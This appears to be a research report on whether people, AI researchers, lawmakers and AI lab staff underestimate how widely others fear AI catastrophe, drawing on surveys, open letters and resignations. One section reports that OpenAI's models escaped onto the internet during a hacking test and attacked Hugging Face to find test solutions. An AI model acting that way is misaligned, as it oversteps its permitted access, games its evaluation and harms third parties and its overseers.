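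The study may also have attracted people who like AI, which could explain some of the result. Participants who judged the general public correctly would then appear to underestimate how much the other participants like AI. Or participants may have hedged by guessing closer to the middle, which would lower their guesses about any common attitude, whether liking or fear.

People's tendency to see themselves in a good light could also contribute. If they think liking new technology is open-minded, they may exaggerate how much they like it and assume others like it less. The same tendency could lead people to underestimate others' fear of AI catastrophe if they see that fear as farsighted, or to overestimate it if they see it as eccentric.

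It is therefore unknown whether people overestimate or underestimate how many others worry about AI catastrophe, and the answer probably depends on the question. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 73% of Americans said they were at least somewhat concerned about human survival. People seem more likely than not to underestimate that share, because hedging toward the middle would lower their guesses and the climate surveys found even larger underestimates of similar majorities. For the 33% who see a high risk of extinction, hedging would raise people's guesses, and there is little reason to expect an error in one direction over the other.

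### Whether the coverage of 2026 has changed people's guesses

The Los Angeles Times described AI escaping human control as a danger once confined to science fiction that was becoming a more pressing concern. The heavy news coverage of that danger in 2026 may have made worried people feel less alone. But nobody measured the gap between actual and perceived worry before the coverage began, so a survey taken now couldn't show whether it had shrunk.

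Most of the coverage was also about what executives and researchers fear, so a person could follow it without learning what her neighbors think.

Some headlines describe public opinion, but not reliably. In September, Landymore wrote that a majority of Americans were terrified of AI, although many of that majority saw only a moderate risk. A reader who took "terrified" literally would overestimate how frightened people were. Six months earlier, Hedrih had used data from 2023 to write that most Americans didn't fear an AI apocalypse. News stories also highlight the most extreme views about AI, as *P(doom) versus AI optimism* points out, and readers can't easily tell from these stories how many people hold those views.

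People may also infer others' views from the effect they expect news to have on other people. *Technological optimism surpasses fear of missing out* (2025) examines how this inference shapes perceived norms around generative AI and people's own adoption of it. The same reasoning about warnings could lead someone who has read a month of alarming stories to conclude that everyone else must be frightened by now, and so to overestimate others' fear without having heard anyone express it.

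The gap between the share of people who worry and the share people guess may have grown even if the guesses have risen, because worry has probably risen too. For example, if the share of worried people rose from 50% to 70% while the average guess rose from 40% to 50%, the underestimate would double from 10 to 20 percentage points.

One survey suggests that people now have better information about how many others worry about AI catastrophe. In Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, 24% of 300 Americans recruited online named AI, or something like robots or computers, among the three most likely causes of human extinction, up from about 7% in the group's earlier American survey. Sampling error can't easily explain a rise this large, although people recruited online may follow AI more closely than the public does. People who think of the danger without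 being reminded are more likely to bring it up, so others have more chances to hear about it.

Pew's figures can help test whether people's guesses about others' concern lag behind actual opinion. Among Americans aged 30 and over, concern about AI in daily life rose mostly between 2021 and 2023, but among those under 30 it has kept rising. If guesses lag, people should underestimate young adults' concern by more than older adults'.

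### Questions that would measure the gap

A pollster could measure the gap by adding six questions to an ordinary survey, in this order:

1. Which three events do you think are most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years?
2. How concerned are you that AI will cause the end of the human race: very, somewhat, not very or not at all?
3. Out of 100 adults in this country who answer that question, how many do you think say "very concerned", and how many say "somewhat concerned"?
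4. For each of those numbers, what are the lowest and highest figures you would consider plausible?
5. Think of the five people you talk to most. How many of them would say they were very or somewhat concerned?
6. In the past month, did you want to bring up this danger with someone but decide not to? If so, why?

The first question is modeled on the Existential Risk Observatory's and has to come before any mention of AI. The second is close to YouGov's April 2023 question, which a pollster could repeat word for word to see how far concern has moved from 46%. The third asks about specific answers to that same question, so nobody has to decide what counts as worried.

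Asking what others would *say* also addresses an objection to the climate surveys, that respondents might adjust their guesses because they think others exaggerate their concern to pollsters. To test this, the pollster could instead ask a random half of respondents how many people truly feel concerned. If their guesses were higher than the other half's guesses about what people would say, this would suggest that respondents think others hide their fear.

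The fourth question tests whether people are confident in their guesses, which is part of the definition of pluralistic ignorance. Someone who guesses 40 and rules out anything above 50 is confident that worried people are a minority, while someone who makes the same guess but would accept anything from 10 to 90 is unsure. Small bonuses for accurate guesses, as in the Australian study, would encourage people to think about their answers, though online respondents might look up a recent poll to earn one.

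To allow for hedging, respondents should also guess how common several other opinions are. For example, they could guess how many people like using AI tools. That would show directly whether people underestimate both liking and fear, or underestimate one and overestimate the other.

The most important result would be how the average guess among concerned people compares with the true share of people who are concerned. An ordinary poll is large enough to measure this. Guesses about AI use in Zhu and Molnar's study had a standard deviation of 22 points. If guesses about concern vary as much, and 600 of 1,000 respondents are concerned, the margin of error would be about 2 points for the average guess of those 600 and about 3 points for the share who are concerned. A 10-point gap would be clear. The pollster should also report how many of the 600 think concerned people are a minority, because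 the average guess could be 55% even if many of them guess 30%.

The pollster can't check each answer to the fifth question without surveying the five people, but the average can help show whether respondents underestimate concern. If 73% of the public is concerned and the sample is representative, respondents should report that, on average, about 3.7 of their five contacts are concerned. The comparison is rough because sociable people are in more people's circles, but an average of 1.5 would be hard to explain without a large underestimate.

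The last question helps show whether worried people stay quiet because they underestimate how many others worry. If those who guess low are no more likely than other worried people to have held back from speaking, the underestimate probably isn't the cause. The reasons people give for holding back would show how many did so because they thought they were alone.

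## Surveys in which AI researchers predict their colleagues' views

AI researchers are the only group found so far to have been surveyed about both their own views on AI risk and what they think their colleagues believe. The main evidence is the NLP Community Metasurvey of May and June 2022, which closed about five months before the release of ChatGPT. NLP, or natural language processing, is the branch of AI that deals with human language.

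*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey in which respondents read statements about disputes in their field and chose agree, weakly agree, weakly disagree or disagree. They had no neutral option, but they could say that a question was ill-posed or that they didn't know enough to answer. After each group of statements, they predicted what percentage of active NLP authors would agree at least weakly, choosing from five 20-point ranges. Of the 480 people who finished, 327 had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years. The results cover only those 327, about 5% of everyone who met that standard.

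The idea came from surveys of philosophers, whose organisers suspected that a field's received wisdom depends on what most people in it think most of the others believe. Michael and colleagues took the midpoint of each predicted range, averaged the midpoints, and compared that average with the share of respondents who actually agreed. They call a clear mismatch a false sociological belief, which is close to a perception gap in this report's sense. In a longer version of the paper, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) give an example of how such beliefs could do harm. A junior researcher may avoid a topic she thinks is important because she expects her field not to value it.

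| Statement | Actually agreed | Average prediction | Perception gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding AGI and its benefits and risks should be a significant priority for NLP researchers | 58% | 56% | −2 points |
| Recent large-scale machine learning is a significant step toward AGI | 57% | 57% | 0 |
| Automation by AI could plausibly change society this century at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 73% | 57% | −16 points |
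| Decisions by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war | 36% | 37% | +1 point |
| Scaling up existing techniques will be enough to solve practically any important NLP problem | 17% | 47% | +30 points |
| NLP researchers should give more priority to insights from other relevant sciences | 82% | 53% | −29 points |
| The field focuses too much on benchmark scores | 88% | 65% | −23 points |

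On average, researchers accurately predicted their colleagues' concern about catastrophe. The one-point gap between predicted and actual concern is well within the sampling error, which would be about 5 points even for a random sample of this size. Researchers also predicted opinion on AGI accurately, but they were badly wrong about opinion on scaling and on other sciences, where the gaps were the largest in the survey.

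### How much the accurate predictions prove

The accurate predictions about AGI are weak evidence that respondents knew their colleagues' views. Someone who knew nothing about those views would probably choose the middle range, which counts as 50%, and the true figures were 57% and 58%. Ignorance may also explain the two largest errors. The average predictions of 47% and 53% are about what respondents would give if they had no idea, and the errors were large because the true figures, 17% and 82%, were far from the middle. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that predictions may have drifted toward 50% because respondents were unsure.

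The prediction about catastrophe is better evidence. Researchers' average prediction was 37%, close to the true figure of 36%. Pure guessing would have given 50%, and hedging halfway toward 50%, as in the earlier examples, would have given 43%. Researchers evidently knew that only a minority held this view, and roughly how large it was.

The ranges are too coarse to reveal small errors, however. If every respondent had correctly chosen 20–40% for the catastrophe statement, the average would have been 30%, an apparent underestimate of 6 points. The statement about the Industrial Revolution is the only one of the four on AGI and major risks that shows a clear gap. Researchers underestimated how many colleagues expected AI to transform society, though hedging could explain much of that too.

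Predictions can also be accurate on average when many individual guesses are wrong. Michael and colleagues describe predictions of support for government regulation of NLP systems as accurate on average, yet 31% of respondents expected 0–20% agreement when the actual figure was 41%. Across all the statements, a typical prediction was off by about 20 percentage points. Some researchers must therefore have greatly underestimated how common concern about catastrophe was, while others greatly overestimated it.

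Respondents also rated their confidence in their predictions. Only 5% were completely confident and another 32% fairly confident, so most lacked the confidence that pluralistic ignorance requires. The completely confident had the largest average error, 20.9 points, compared with 18.5 for those who were only slightly confident.

The whole sample's average prediction of 37% can't show whether worried researchers felt alone. But if false consensus led those who thought catastrophe plausible to predict higher figures than the others did, their own average was above 37%, and they slightly overestimated how many colleagues agreed with them. Splitting the existing predictions by respondents' own answers would settle this without a new survey.

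### What the 36% counts

A respondent could agree that a catastrophe is plausible without worrying about it. About 23% of respondents thought both that a catastrophe was plausible and that NLP research would have a good effect on the world. They may have considered a catastrophe unlikely, or thought the benefits were worth the risk.

The figure could also be too low. Some respondents objected that "all-out nuclear war" was too strong a comparison and said they would have agreed with a milder statement. Others disliked the idea that AI makes decisions, since people choose how to train and deploy it. Agreement also varied by group, at 46% among women and 53% among people who considered themselves part of an underrepresented minority.

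The sample may have distorted the comparison between predicted and actual opinion. People in the United States made up 58% of respondents but 35% of members of the field's main professional association, while people in Asia and the Pacific made up 8% of respondents and 26% of members. Most respondents used Twitter to follow the field. If people interested in AGI were also more likely to take part, fewer than 36% of NLP researchers thought catastrophe plausible, and the average prediction was too high.

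Michael and colleagues suspect that prominent voices and social media distort researchers' picture of their field. Enthusiasts for scaling were easy to find online in 2022, which would explain why respondents thought there were so many of them. Another result fits the idea of self-silencing. About two thirds of respondents said that most NLP research was of dubious scientific value, but they predicted that fewer than half would. In the longer paper, Michael and colleagues offer one possible explanation, that critics of the field's standards are less likely to speak in public.

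Publishing a survey's results can change what researchers know about each other. Michael and colleagues remark that researchers already knew AGI was controversial, and that from the survey they could now learn that their colleagues knew it too. This would be a step toward common knowledge if the results were widely read.

Outsiders may have judged NLP researchers' views less accurately than the researchers themselves did. In an online discussion of the survey, one reader interested in AI risk wrote that they had expected fewer NLP researchers to take AGI seriously or consider it potentially catastrophic. This is a single anecdote about someone judging another group, but it suggests that people who worry about AI can underestimate how many researchers share their concern, even if the researchers don't make the same mistake.

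### Groups in which worry is the norm

Katja Grace argues that pressure to conform could silence an *unworried* engineer, so it makes sense to look at groups where fear of AI is common. In 2024, the company AE Studio surveyed about 125 researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. It also surveyed about 250 effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has put a lot of money into reducing risks from AI. Respondents first said whether they agreed with various statements, then whether they thought their community as a whole did.

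The effective altruists overestimated their community's enthusiasm for work on AI risk. On a five-point scale of how promising that work was, they rated it 3.84 on average but predicted that the community's average would be 4.43. They also overestimated support for making the long-term future the movement's main focus, which about a quarter of them favored.

The alignment researchers overestimated how pessimistic their colleagues were. Most didn't expect AGI within five years, but they predicted that the community did. They were more hopeful about making significant progress on alignment before AGI than they expected others to be. They also wrongly predicted that their colleagues would see progress in AI capabilities as incompatible with progress in alignment. But they were good at predicting which research directions the community considered promising.

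These errors overestimate how worried others are, so they wouldn't make a worried person feel alone. A hopeful alignment researcher might keep quiet because she thinks everyone around her expects the worst, but AE Studio didn't test whether anyone kept quiet for this reason.

The size of the errors is hard to judge because the questions didn't ask researchers to predict a percentage. Suppose 60 of 100 researchers are hopeful and all 100 know it. All 100 could then agree that the community is hopeful, and comparing 100% with 60% would wrongly suggest that they had overestimated how many of their colleagues were hopeful. The result about AGI within five years is more convincing because predictions leaned the opposite way from actual opinion.

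AE Studio recruited nearly all its respondents by posting on two online forums, and offered to donate $40 to charity for each eligible respondent. One commenter, who had abandoned the survey partway through, guessed that it had mostly attracted junior people on the edge of the field. AE Studio replied that about 80% of the alignment sample had funding for their work, about 75% had done it for more than a year, and respondents included staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and other well-known organisations. This partly answers the objection, but AE Studio listed every organisation with at least one respondent, without showing how many came from each.

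A more serious criticism came from a researcher who works on a larger survey of effective altruists. In that survey, the most involved members gave AI risk higher priority than global poverty or animal welfare, whereas AE Studio's respondents rated it below both. If the larger survey is right, AE Studio's respondents may have predicted their community's views correctly and only seemed wrong because they were an unusual sample. AE Studio replied that the surveys had asked different questions, since a cause can seem promising without deserving the most money. The two sides didn't resolve the dispute. The criticism doesn't apply to the alignment researchers' predictions.

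### Main worries and chances of extinction

Surveys of AI researchers' own views can seem to contradict each other even more than public polls do. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London, 2026) reports that about 3% of researchers named existential risk as their main worry. But in an earlier survey of 2,778 researchers by Grace and her colleagues, half put the chance of AI causing human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 5% or more, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

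The London team invited 99,516 people who had published AI papers to take part in June and July 2024, and analyzed 4,260 responses. One question asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted 3,718 written answers by hand into up to three categories each. Malicious use was the most common at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and effects on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk was at 3.4%.

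That category doesn't include everyone whose main worry was related to catastrophe. Another 4.0% mentioned alignment and control, 2.0% advanced AI, 1.6% safety in general, and 1.0% humans losing their power or purpose. If all these answers were about catastrophe and none fell into two categories, the total would be 12%. The true total is probably lower, because some of the worries about control concerned ordinary high-stakes decisions. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, writes that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story", partly because more people worried about controlling or aligning future AI than named existential risk.

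O'Donovan and colleagues object to surveys that ask for the probability of extinction. They argue that such surveys treat researchers as experts at prediction and hide how uncertain and varied the researchers' opinions are. Other critics told Scientific American that the questions encourage alarm. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part because some questions assumed that people would eventually build machines able to outperform humans at every task. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part but regretted it, complaining that the survey didn't specify how extinction would happen. Grace replied that there should be at least one survey on whether most researchers consider existential risk a concern.

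The critics are right that a stated probability of 5% may reflect little thought. But asking for one main worry leaves out a researcher's other worries. A researcher could think that AI has a 5% chance of ending humanity and is certain to spread misinformation, and name misinformation because it is already happening. Readers therefore can't conclude from the 3% that the other 97% dismiss extinction, or from the 50% that half of researchers fear it.

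Neither sample is clearly better. About 7.6% of the people the London team invited started the survey, and about 5.3% finished. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher, suggested that Grace's email invitations would attract junior people and those keen to be heard, but the London team also recruited by email. Answers also varied with opinions about AGI, as 5% of the London respondents who thought AGI inevitable worried about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who didn't.

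The difference between the two kinds of question matters more for beliefs about colleagues than which survey is better. If researchers mostly discuss their main worries at work, they will rarely hear about extinction, even from colleagues who think it possible. A worried researcher could even come to underestimate her colleagues' concern if she reads the 3% figure as the share of her field that takes the danger seriously.

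### Surveys since 2024

No survey from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated the metasurvey's question about catastrophe. O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers about their own worries but not about their colleagues'. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed AI experts about their disagreements and described the online debate as increasingly tribal, with insults such as "doomer". Researchers who expect to be called doomers have a reason to keep quiet even if they know how many colleagues agree with them.

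In the closest successor, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of experts to predict what percentage of the panel would, in December 2030, choose each of several descriptions of how fast AI had progressed. Comparing the predictions with the panel's actual choices will show how well experts anticipate each other's judgment of the pace of AI, but not of its dangers. One critic pointed out that someone who is 51% sure that 30% of the panel will choose a scenario gives the same answer as someone who is 99% sure.

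The best direct evidence goes against the idea that AI researchers underestimate each other's concern about catastrophe, but it is four years old and comes from one branch of the field. Only 22% of the survey's respondents worked in industry. The respondents also predicted the views of thousands of authors, most of whom they had never met. An engineer at an AI company may know roughly what her field thinks without knowing whether her teammates are worried.

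## Reports of private worry among lawmakers and AI company staff

Nobody seems to have surveyed lawmakers or AI company staff on how worried they think their colleagues are. The closest evidence is what people in these groups have said publicly and what others report them saying in private. Much of it comes from people who campaign about the dangers of AI.

### Private conversations with elected officials

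Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, has been talking to elected officials about AI since mid-2023. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he describes a dinner where he encouraged the other guests to tell an official what they really thought. The boldest concern anyone raised was that future AI might help Iranians work out how to build nuclear material. The official replied that he had much bigger worries. He thought self-improving AI could wipe out humanity, and that this could start in as little as three years.

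If Soares remembers the dinner correctly, it was the guests who hid their fear, presumably because they expected an official to find it strange. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, Soares tells a very similar story in which the guests brought up terrorists, so the two accounts may describe the same dinner.

Soares says people sometimes tell him that officials are only saying what their supporters want to hear. That is possible even here, since an official who knew his dinner companions' reputations could have guessed that talk of extinction would please them. Soares isn't free to share all the details of such dinners, so nobody else can check.

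He also reports that some members of Congress praised the book privately in 2025, but none would endorse it publicly. National security professionals were more willing to do so. Soares thinks he and Yudkowsky approached only seven, of whom five praised the book strongly and one gave a qualified statement. Several of those who endorsed it had already left government, including two former directors on the White House National Security Council, so holding office may make an endorsement riskier. But publicly praising a book with that title commits a politician to much more than being worried, and Soares doesn't report that any of these members thought they were alone in worrying.

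A better example of someone underestimating others is a friend of Soares who helped write SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that was vetoed. Soares had advised making the bill much more explicit about extinction. The friend concluded from the veto that even the mild version had been slightly too controversial, while Soares concluded that politicians had never understood what the bill was for. When the book's endorsements came in, the friend said the endorsements were "slightly breaking" their model of which views people in Washington consider acceptable. The friend had apparently thought Washington less receptive than it was, but remains unsure whether a bolder bill would have done better.

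If Soares is reporting these stories accurately, some officials fear extinction and say so in private. His stories can't establish how many do, because he mostly meets officials who are willing to discuss AI with him. He also has a cause to promote, and the post about courage includes a request to preorder the book.

Other testimony suggests that many lawmakers aren't privately worried. An Anthropic employee wrote anonymously in July 2026 that many politicians still seemed to think AI's capabilities might be marketing. *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?*, a page on the website for Soares and Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, identifies a lack of understanding as the main obstacle to recognizing the threat. The page also collects public statements that politicians from both parties had made by the summer of 2025. One of them called artificial superintelligence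 (AI far more capable than people) "one of the largest existential threats that we face right now".

### What lawmakers said at a House roundtable

On 16 April 2026, a House of Representatives subcommittee held a roundtable on AI with executives and academics. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) reports that the discussion turned toward existential questions. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether anyone on the panel believed the AI race might be "simultaneously engineering our own destruction".

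Only one of the eight lawmakers in the account, Crane, asked about anything like extinction. Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, feared that Congress would fail to set sensible limits and that in ten years "the house is on fire". Min feared a revolution if Congress didn't prepare for AI's effects on people in their districts. Others brought up sensitive government data, fake pornography and AI's energy use, and one mostly admired what AI could do for factories.

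Crane could raise the subject by asking a question, without saying he believed it, much as Katja Grace describes people asking whether anyone else can smell smoke. But he may simply have wanted to know. Robert Atkinson, the founder of a technology think tank, told the lawmakers he didn't think AI would kill us, though he wanted the government to fund safety research. The account gives no sign that lawmakers left with a different idea of how worried their colleagues were.

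### An unspoken rule at work

In 2022, a researcher who began their career in the AI lab of a large technology company described trying to talk to colleagues about large-scale risks. The researcher said that bringing up AGI safety was a faux pas, even at lunch. It distracted people from their work, and it was rude because it implied that the work might be harmful. It also lowered the speaker's status by associating them with an online community that colleagues found politically suspect.

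All three reasons could keep a worried employee quiet even if she knew exactly how many colleagues shared her fear. They could also keep her quiet in a lab where nobody else was worried, and the researcher doesn't say that colleagues were hiding anything. The group wasn't working on anything close to AGI, so many of its members may have thought the subject irrelevant.

The researcher also thought that most AI practitioners take their moral cues from what their peers reward, and that good arguments do little to change their minds. If so, a public statement by respected colleagues could make AI danger an acceptable subject. But it could also cause new worry, so a rise in open concern wouldn't by itself show that people had been hiding theirs.

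### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces the list as it stood that day, with 867 named signatories and 267 anonymous ones.

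The number of signatures is a poor measure of how many people fear catastrophe. Signatories agreed that there was a real risk of AI capabilities growing beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them, but they didn't mention extinction or call for an immediate slowdown. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic wrote that he didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes other disagreements. For example, Danny Sawyer of Google thought careless pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he thought a planned attempt would be better than a panicked one.

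The AI commentator thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thinks the letter had to be worded mildly to get so many signatures. Soares complained that it was still "softpedaling". Some worried people probably signed a weaker statement than they would have written themselves. They may have been silencing themselves because they feared how a stronger one would sound, but they could equally have been making a sensible compromise with colleagues who disagreed.

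thezvi quotes a calculation that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed the letter by the evening of 28 July, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google's AI lab. The calculation used LinkedIn headcounts, which presumably include many people who don't build AI. Anthropic's staff may be more worried than the others, or they may find it easier to admit worry because their chief executive also signed. The people who didn't sign may have disagreed with the letter, never seen it, or stayed silent for some other reason.

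### Coxon's resignation and the replies

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced his resignation on 8 September, shortly before that month's polls. He had worked there for four months, and before that at OpenAI. He wrote that both companies were racing toward self-improving superintelligence, and that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

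He also said that many executives and senior researchers choose their words carefully in public to sound reasonable, but that he hears the same people express fear in private, according to translations of his posts in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* and Dalmacija Danas' *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz*.

If Coxon is right, these people keep quiet about their fear in public but have told at least some of their colleagues. The public might therefore underestimate their fear, but those colleagues know about it, so this isn't pluralistic ignorance inside the companies. Coxon also said that many people at OpenAI hadn't fully taken in what was at stake for civilization, so he thought many of them weren't worried enough. That is a different explanation for silence than hidden fear.

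Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at over 10% and said Anthropic didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports that Samuel Marks, another Anthropic team leader, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If Marks is right, junior staff who mostly talk to each other could underestimate how worried people at their company are. Amodei then said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, according to paddo (2026) in *I Agree With Jacob*.

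Coxon, Hubinger and Amodei had all signed the July letter under their own names. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, Amodei and many others had also been giving its journalists similar warnings for years. The episode therefore fits the threshold models, in which one person speaks and others find the courage to follow, less well than it first appears. The audience had certainly grown. Coxon's posts had 169 million views by 13 September, which paddo puts at 28 times the figure for the safety researcher Jan Leike's earlier resignation from OpenAI.

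### The response from Congress

Members of both parties had responded by the next afternoon. Axios quotes Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, as saying AI companies are in a "blind race to build a death machine first". Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said guardrails were needed.

Several of the others were repeating positions they had already taken publicly. Representative Ted Lieu renewed his call for an AI kill switch, and Senator Bernie Sanders had already proposed a ban on superintelligence. Representative Greg Casar, who called the situation an emergency, had joined Sanders the week before in introducing legislation for a ban, according to Common Dreams.

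Cruz's public position is more likely to have changed. Soares quotes him as saying earlier that regulation would put the United States behind China, and describes him as rather dismissive in January 2025 when he asked Elon Musk about killer robots. Cruz may have been privately worried all along, become worried because of the events of 2026, or noticed that voters were worried as elections approached. We can't tell which from his statements alone.

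Representative Don Beyer hoped that such warnings would help his colleagues understand the need for broad regulation, so he evidently thought many of them didn't yet. He may have been right, since Common Dreams reports a complaint that the Senate committee responsible for technology had no AI hearings scheduled for the next four months. The committee's members might share the fear but keep quiet about it, or they might think other subjects matter more.

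### Did people speak because others agreed?

If people had been keeping quiet because they underestimated others' worry, some of those who spoke out in 2026 might be expected to say they did so after learning how many others agreed. None of the best-known signatories or politicians seems to have given that reason.

Three signatories wanted the statement to inform other people about how widely their views were shared. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because it would help establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, wrote that coordination would become possible once people in the United States, China and the various companies saw that the others also wanted to slow down. David Clyde of OpenAI was quite afraid of any future without a negotiated slowdown, and thought that demonstrating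 broad agreement was a valuable step. All three evidently thought that agreement was wider than others realised, but they don't say that they had been mistaken about this themselves or had kept quiet as a result.

An observer, thezvi, made the plainest admission of an underestimate, calling the letter strong evidence that support for preventing human extinction was "stronger than we thought". Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts the future of AI, became more optimistic that people would choose wisely, largely because of the letter. Both had long written publicly about AI risk, so underestimating others' support hadn't kept them from speaking out.

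If many employees had been silent only because they thought they were alone, a large number should have signed the letter after it was published. From 28 July, anyone at these companies could see that more than 1,100 people in the industry had signed, and the list was still open. Nolan gives a total of more than 1,300 in September, so the total probably grew by around 15%. This is weak evidence against that explanation, because employees might not have bothered to add their names to a letter that had already made the news. Some of the people who signed before publication may also have done so after hearing which colleagues had agreed to sign.

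Some of the 267 anonymous signatories may have withheld their names out of embarrassment, but others probably feared consequences at work. Telling this second group how many people agreed with them would not remove that risk.

### Contracts, money and competition

According to The Hill, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published a letter in 2024 saying that "broad confidentiality agreements" blocked them from voicing their concerns. Six of them signed anonymously.

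Money is another reason for staff to keep quiet. Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. He still owned shares in OpenAI. Employees who stay have more to lose by damaging their company, especially as both companies prepare to go public. But talk of extinction might also make a company's technology sound powerful and raise the value of its shares, which is why Coxon pointed out that he no longer stood to gain from Anthropic's valuation. Hubinger and Marks spoke while still employed there, so contracts and shares don't keep everyone quiet.

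Competition better explains why worried people keep building AI than why they keep quiet. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes industry leaders who increasingly think a slowdown may be needed but can't risk slowing down alone. In a true prisoner's dilemma, each company does better by racing, whatever its rivals do, so learning that they are worried too doesn't help. Klingner's hope applies instead when each company would prefer to slow down if the others did. Common knowledge of shared worry could then help, though the companies would still need a way to check that everyone had slowed down.

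### Party leaders and real disagreement

Party pressure is another plausible reason for politicians to keep quiet about their worries. In 2025, Vice President J.D. Vance argued that regulation would protect large technology companies from new competitors. A Republican who wanted strict limits on AI would have had to contradict him, even if many colleagues privately agreed with her. But none of the lawmakers in these accounts says that party leaders kept them quiet, and Crane and Cruz both raised the dangers in public.

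Vance may also have disagreed with the proposed solution rather than hidden his fear. When an interviewer asked whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause. Someone can fear AI and still oppose the laws that worried people want, so an advocate who assumes that everyone who opposes a bill is unworried will underestimate how many people are worried.

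### What the Hugging Face attack changed

New incidents are the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped onto the internet during a test of their hacking ability and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to The Decoder, OpenAI said the models had concluded that Hugging Face might hold solutions to the test. The letter came out later that month, and one signatory, Walker Smith of Meta, called the attack a clear warning sign that people weren't ready for such systems.

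The attack changed some people's views as well as what they were willing to say. thezvi writes that before the attack he would have opposed forcing companies to slow down, and that OpenAI in particular might now need to halt and fix its problems. Coxon thought the attack had made agreements between American companies more feasible.

Two other public statements came before Coxon's resignation, so it can't have prompted them. On 3 September, state lawmakers behind three AI safety laws called recent incidents a "warning shot" in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). Three days later, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

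The attack may also have made it easier for people to voice an old worry by giving them the kind of citable evidence that Grace describes. A signatory who mentioned Hugging Face might have become worried that month, or might have been worried for years and been glad to have an example. Interviewers could try to tell these cases apart by asking signatories when they first became worried and whom they told.

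## Experiments that tell people how common their view is

Interviews with people who signed the July letter would rely on their memories of when and why they had kept quiet. In a randomized experiment, which avoids this problem, researchers tell a random group how many others share a view and tell the rest nothing. The same news reaches both groups, so a difference between them that is too large to be due to chance must come from the message.

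No published trial seems to have told people how common fear of AI catastrophe is. The laboratory experiments on attitudes toward AI that appeared in June 2026 measured whether people intended to use AI, not whether they spoke about its dangers. The available trials are about climate change, women's jobs, immigration, protest and drinking, so they offer only suggestive evidence about AI.

Few of these experiments measured whether people spoke up. A message can correct people's estimates of public opinion without making them speak up more. They may also tell researchers that they are now more willing to speak, and then stay quiet. It therefore matters a lot whether researchers measured only people's new estimates, also asked about their intentions, or recorded what they said or did.

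### A climate message in 11 countries

Sandra Geiger, Köhler and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of whether correcting people makes them more willing to speak, in *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change*. (She is not the Geiger of Geiger and Swim.) They recruited 3,653 adults online in Brazil, Canada, China, Germany, India, Indonesia, Italy, Japan, Mexico, Poland and Thailand. In every country, people underestimated how many of their compatriots thought humans were at least partly responsible for climate change. The gap was smallest in Indonesia, at 7.5 percentage points, and largest in Brazil, at 20.8.

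The researchers then reminded everyone of their own guess and told a randomly chosen half of them the true figure for their country, which came from a 2020 YouGov survey. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how willing they were to express their opinion on climate change among strangers from their own country.

Among the roughly 3,360 participants who believed in human-caused climate change, the message raised willingness to speak by 0.05 standard deviations. Both groups averaged about 5.4 on the scale. If willingness follows a bell curve and 10% of people would speak up without the message, an effect of this size would raise that share to about 10.9%.

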